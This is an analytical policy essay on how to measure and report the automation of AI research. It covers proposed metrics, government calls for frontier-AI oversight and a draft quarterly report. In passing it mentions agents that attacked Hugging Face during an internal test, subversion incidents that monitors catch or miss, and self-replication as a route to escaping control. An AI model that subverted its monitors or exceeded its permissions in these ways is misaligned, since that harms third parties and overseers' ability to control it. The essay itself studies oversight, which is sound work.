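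Two further metrics test whether human approval is a real check on agents' work. A permission list sets out what agents may do without approval, such as starting a training run. It takes fairly little work to compile, but staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. In a retrospective, the company counts the defects in a random sample of agents' work and compares them with how closely people reviewed each item. If approved code has as many defects as code that nobody read, the approval may be a formality. The counts may also be similar because reviewers concentrated on the riskiest code, so the company should compare changes of similar difficulty.

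| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Whether people still add anything | Companies | The gap depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Companies | A larger training run can look like a better method |
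| Staff views of their productivity, by team | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research | Companies, using surveys that outsiders design | People misjudge their own gains and may stop counting work that AI has taken over |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | How far people still set the direction | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |
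| Number of researchers, by team | Whether AI is replacing staff, and how many people remain to supervise it | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | People may become more valuable until AI can do everything, so numbers may rise |

The remaining two metrics are tests of research ability and of misaligned behaviour, which developers already publish.

The second row of the table is easy to misread because some methods work much better with more compute. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. A developer that only increased its compute could therefore appear to have discovered a better algorithm.

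Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened, and they may barely shift when the most important change occurs. If AI does everything except choose the research direction, people's choices may still limit the pace of progress. When AI takes over that last task, the automated share of the work rises only slightly, but progress could speed up sharply.

### What developers do not yet report

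In October 2026 the research organisation RAND published a taxonomy of self-improvement activity, with policy options meant to work well whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Sarma and colleagues, who wrote it, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. But they also found no systematic reporting on what share of research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI's ideas improve models. Without such reports, outsiders might not know if an undisclosed system had begun to do either.

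The 14 metrics would cover the first two gaps fairly well, but none traces a model's improvement to the ideas behind it. Anthropic tried to do this for Mythos Preview by interviewing the people involved, which tends to miss AI's help with testing an idea. A better record would list, for each major improvement, who proposed it, who carried it out and how long each stage took.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the available information is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". It also says that early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of progress in automating AI research. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Two companies could both comply but describe their procedures in ways that nobody could compare.

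### The September proposal to governments

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask governments to consider requiring developers to report standard indicators. Its many authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Staff at rival developers can evidently agree on what needs measuring, although co-authoring a paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

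The case for urgency rests partly on r, the return to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research. The pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months if AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else held progress back. They acknowledge that the data are limited and that the evidence on experimental compute is mixed.

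The proposed reports would therefore cover possible bottlenecks and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They would also give governments evidence of whether an explosion had begun, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. They would also cover who supervises the systems, how companies decide to use them more widely, and incidents inside the company.

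This is a good list of subjects, but most of its terms are undefined. A "contribution" could be a line of code or an idea that took a year to develop. The paper also suggests that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Regulators could enforce such a limit only if there were an agreed scale for measuring capability.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also want governments to consider independent evaluation before a company starts using a model internally, isolated environments for some tests, and the option to pause particular research workloads. The strictest duties would apply to companies at the frontier of automated research or above a capability threshold. These measures would apply before a model's public release, when it may already have spent months improving its successor.

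### The heads of state's call

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it, and the signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). None of the countries that signed is home to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

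The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

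These requests cover several parts of an agreed method but supply none of them. The call doesn't mention recursive self-improvement or explain how an evaluator should test for loss of control. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds. Testing "before deployment" could come too late if deployment means public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an internal model during a test, so standards would have to cover internal use and how tests are contained.

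The Future of Life Institute replied a week later in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Brakel (2026) called the proposed institution and on-site inspectors "excellent first steps". He asked for binding oversight and opposed any law that would shield the companies from liability. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware verification technology that could support a future US-China deal, and to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe.

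Brakel is right that governments don't need to wait for a perfect measurement before they set limits, but they would need to decide which uses of AI to limit. A limit on any AI help with a later model would stop ordinary coding assistance, while a limit on only full automation would not yet affect any disclosed system.

### What exists and what governments have only promised

The EU's Code of Practice already defines loss of control and sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also requires some developers to disclose training compute, which many stopped publishing in 2024, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. These provisions help to measure the two risks, but compute alone can't show whether AI is speeding up research. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that the mandatory frameworks, including the Code and the laws in California and New York, either don't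 adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

National institutes have working tests for parts of the problem. The UK institute's self-replication tests measure one ability a system would need to escape control. Singapore's institute helps develop evaluation tools and common best practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. If two institutes ran the same test on the same model and published the difference between their results, others would learn how much the score depended on who ran it.

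El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the UN's independent scientific panel on AI has published its first thematic brief. UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. The panel could give countries a shared account of the evidence, but the proposed institution for standards and verification is still only an idea.

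US and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns the day before the call appeared, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that they pledged further talks on AI safety. After the two presidents met later that week, the United States announced an incident channel and a wider dialogue, according to Axios. The two countries can warn each other without an agreed method, but each must still decide which incidents to report. If one reports every agent that exceeds its permissions and the other reports only those that cause damage, comparing their counts will help little in judging whose systems are safer.

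The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could do much of this work. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would write guidelines for managing rapid capability improvement and help lead a consortium on verification technology. The money could pay for evaluators who don't depend on developers, but they would still need access to developers' records.

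### A report for one developer over one quarter

A first common report could have eight fields. The table combines proposed metrics with the measurements that Anthropic and METR have tried. Its last column applies to a typical frontier developer in late 2026.

| Field | Definition and baseline | Uncertainty | Public text or confidential annex | Can the developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
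| Pace | Index points gained in the past 12 months, divided by the yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025 | Statistical interval and range across analysis choices | Ratio public; scores of unreleased models in the annex | Yes, if it has scored its internal models |
| AI's effect on pace | Present pace divided by the pace expected without AI | Range, with other causes considered | Range public; reasoning in the annex | Only as a judgement |
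| Research spending | Shares for staff, for experiments and training, and for running AI researchers, compared with a year earlier | Share of compute that the company could not classify | Annex | Partly; it knows the totals but may not have classified the compute |
| Automation | Share of research at each level from no AI to full autonomy, compared with the previous quarter | How often staff and AI give the same rating | Public | Partly; Anthropic has published ratings made by AI |
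| Human review | Review time per AI-written change and defects in a random sample, compared with the previous quarter | Sampling interval | Public | Rarely, without new tracking |
| Subversion | Incidents per million hours of agent work, by severity, compared with the previous quarter | Share of staged attempts that monitors caught | Rates public; transcripts in the annex | Partly; definitions and detection are incomplete |
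| Permissions | Actions that agents may take without approval, with changes since the previous quarter | Known exceptions | Summary public; details in the annex | Yes |
| Loss of control | Evidence about means, motive and opportunity, compared with the previous assessment | Dissenting opinions | Conclusions public; sensitive evidence in the annex | Only as a judgement in words |

The pace field needs a fixed baseline because developers' policies use different ones. OpenAI's 2025 policy set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. Anthropic's baseline depends on when AI's help became significant, and using METR's fixed dates avoids a debate over when that was. Progress in METR's period may have been unusually slow, so the developer could add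 a second baseline. It should still keep the first, so that a later ratio does not change only because the baseline did.

Although the report is quarterly, it should measure pace over a full year. Suppose each model's index score has a standard error of two points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, and a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. If a developer's pace rose from 12 points a year to 22.8, it would gain 5.7 points in a quarter, with an interval from 0.2 to 11.2. That interval includes the 3 points it would have gained at the old rate, so the quarterly result could not show a change of pace. Over a year, the interval is 17.3 to 28.3, which excludes the old rate.

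The incident count should cover the quarter itself and include an estimate of the incidents that monitors missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next, while the share of staged attempts it catches rises from 50% to 80%. The estimated true number of incidents falls from 80 to 75. If the 80% comes from catching 16 of 20 staged attempts, the actual catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and the true number of incidents from about 64 to 107. If it comes from catching 160 of 200, the range for incidents narrows to about 70 to 81. The public report should therefore include the number of staged attempts as well as the percentage caught.

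The annex would go to the outside evaluator and a government body. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could publish industry-wide aggregates of confidential figures. An average can keep each company's figure private when several take part, but if only two report, each can work out the other's. Averages can also hide the developer that matters most. If four companies report an unchanged pace and a fifth has tripled its own, the average is 1.4 times the earlier pace. Publishing the highest figure without the company's name would reveal the tripling, though competitors might guess which company it was.

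For the outside check, an evaluator could choose two of the eight fields at random after the developer has submitted its report, then recalculate them from the original records. If the same field were false every quarter, the evaluator would have a 25% chance of checking it each time and a 68% chance of checking it at least once over a year (1 − 0.75⁴). This would take far less work than repeating METR's November assessment every quarter, which would occupy about two people full-time. An annual assessment could then examine the fields that depend on judgement.

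The report also needs a rule for what happens when a result looks dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. One starting rule would require a fuller assessment whenever the upper end of the pace interval exceeded two. METR's interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, would trigger that assessment even though its central estimate, 1.9, is below two. A false alarm would take up some evaluators' time, so the rule could be cautious. A pause would be much more disruptive and should require stronger evidence, unless the incident report showed an immediate danger.

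### The case against a common report

A detailed report could help competitors, some fields much more than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in commercial sensitivity, capital share as moderate and the distribution of compute as high. A competitor could infer a research strategy from a sudden shift of compute into one kind of training, but would learn little from review time per change. Putting the most sensitive fields in an annex deals with much of this problem, but it also gives a government valuable information. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Rules that apply the same trigger to every company would make favouritism easier to notice.

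Developers will also have reasons to improve the figures without improving what the figures measure. A company worried about regulation could make its permission list look strict by requiring a person to click "approve" on every change. The review field makes this harder to hide. If staff spent 5,000 hours reviewing 100,000 changes, they spent an average of three minutes on each, and a high defect rate would suggest that three minutes was not enough. A company could falsify both fields, but the evaluator might find that they didn't match the company's staffing records.

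A stronger objection is that standards could be fixed too early. If regulators had chosen AI's share of code as their main indicator in early 2025, it would already have little room to show further change. They might also have set a threshold for it that meant little in practice. The first standard should therefore be stricter about which records developers keep than about how they calculate metrics. A developer that keeps dated benchmark results, job logs and incident transcripts, rather than only an official score, can later calculate a better metric for earlier quarters. When the formula changes, developers could report both versions for a year so that readers can see the difference.

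The most serious danger is that companies and governments will keep measuring when they should act. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restarted its experiments despite several warning signs. An extra item in a report would not have helped unless somebody had a duty to respond to it. Companies can also use reports as an excuse to wait for next quarter's result, but some safeguards are worth having whatever the result is. For example, isolating dangerous tests makes sense whether research is 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before.

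Quarterly reporting would also become less useful as progress sped up. If a developer publishes six weeks after the quarter ends, its figures are about three months old on average. At ten times today's pace, those three months would contain almost two and a half years of progress. A developer should therefore immediately report a serious subversion incident or a sudden jump in research ability.
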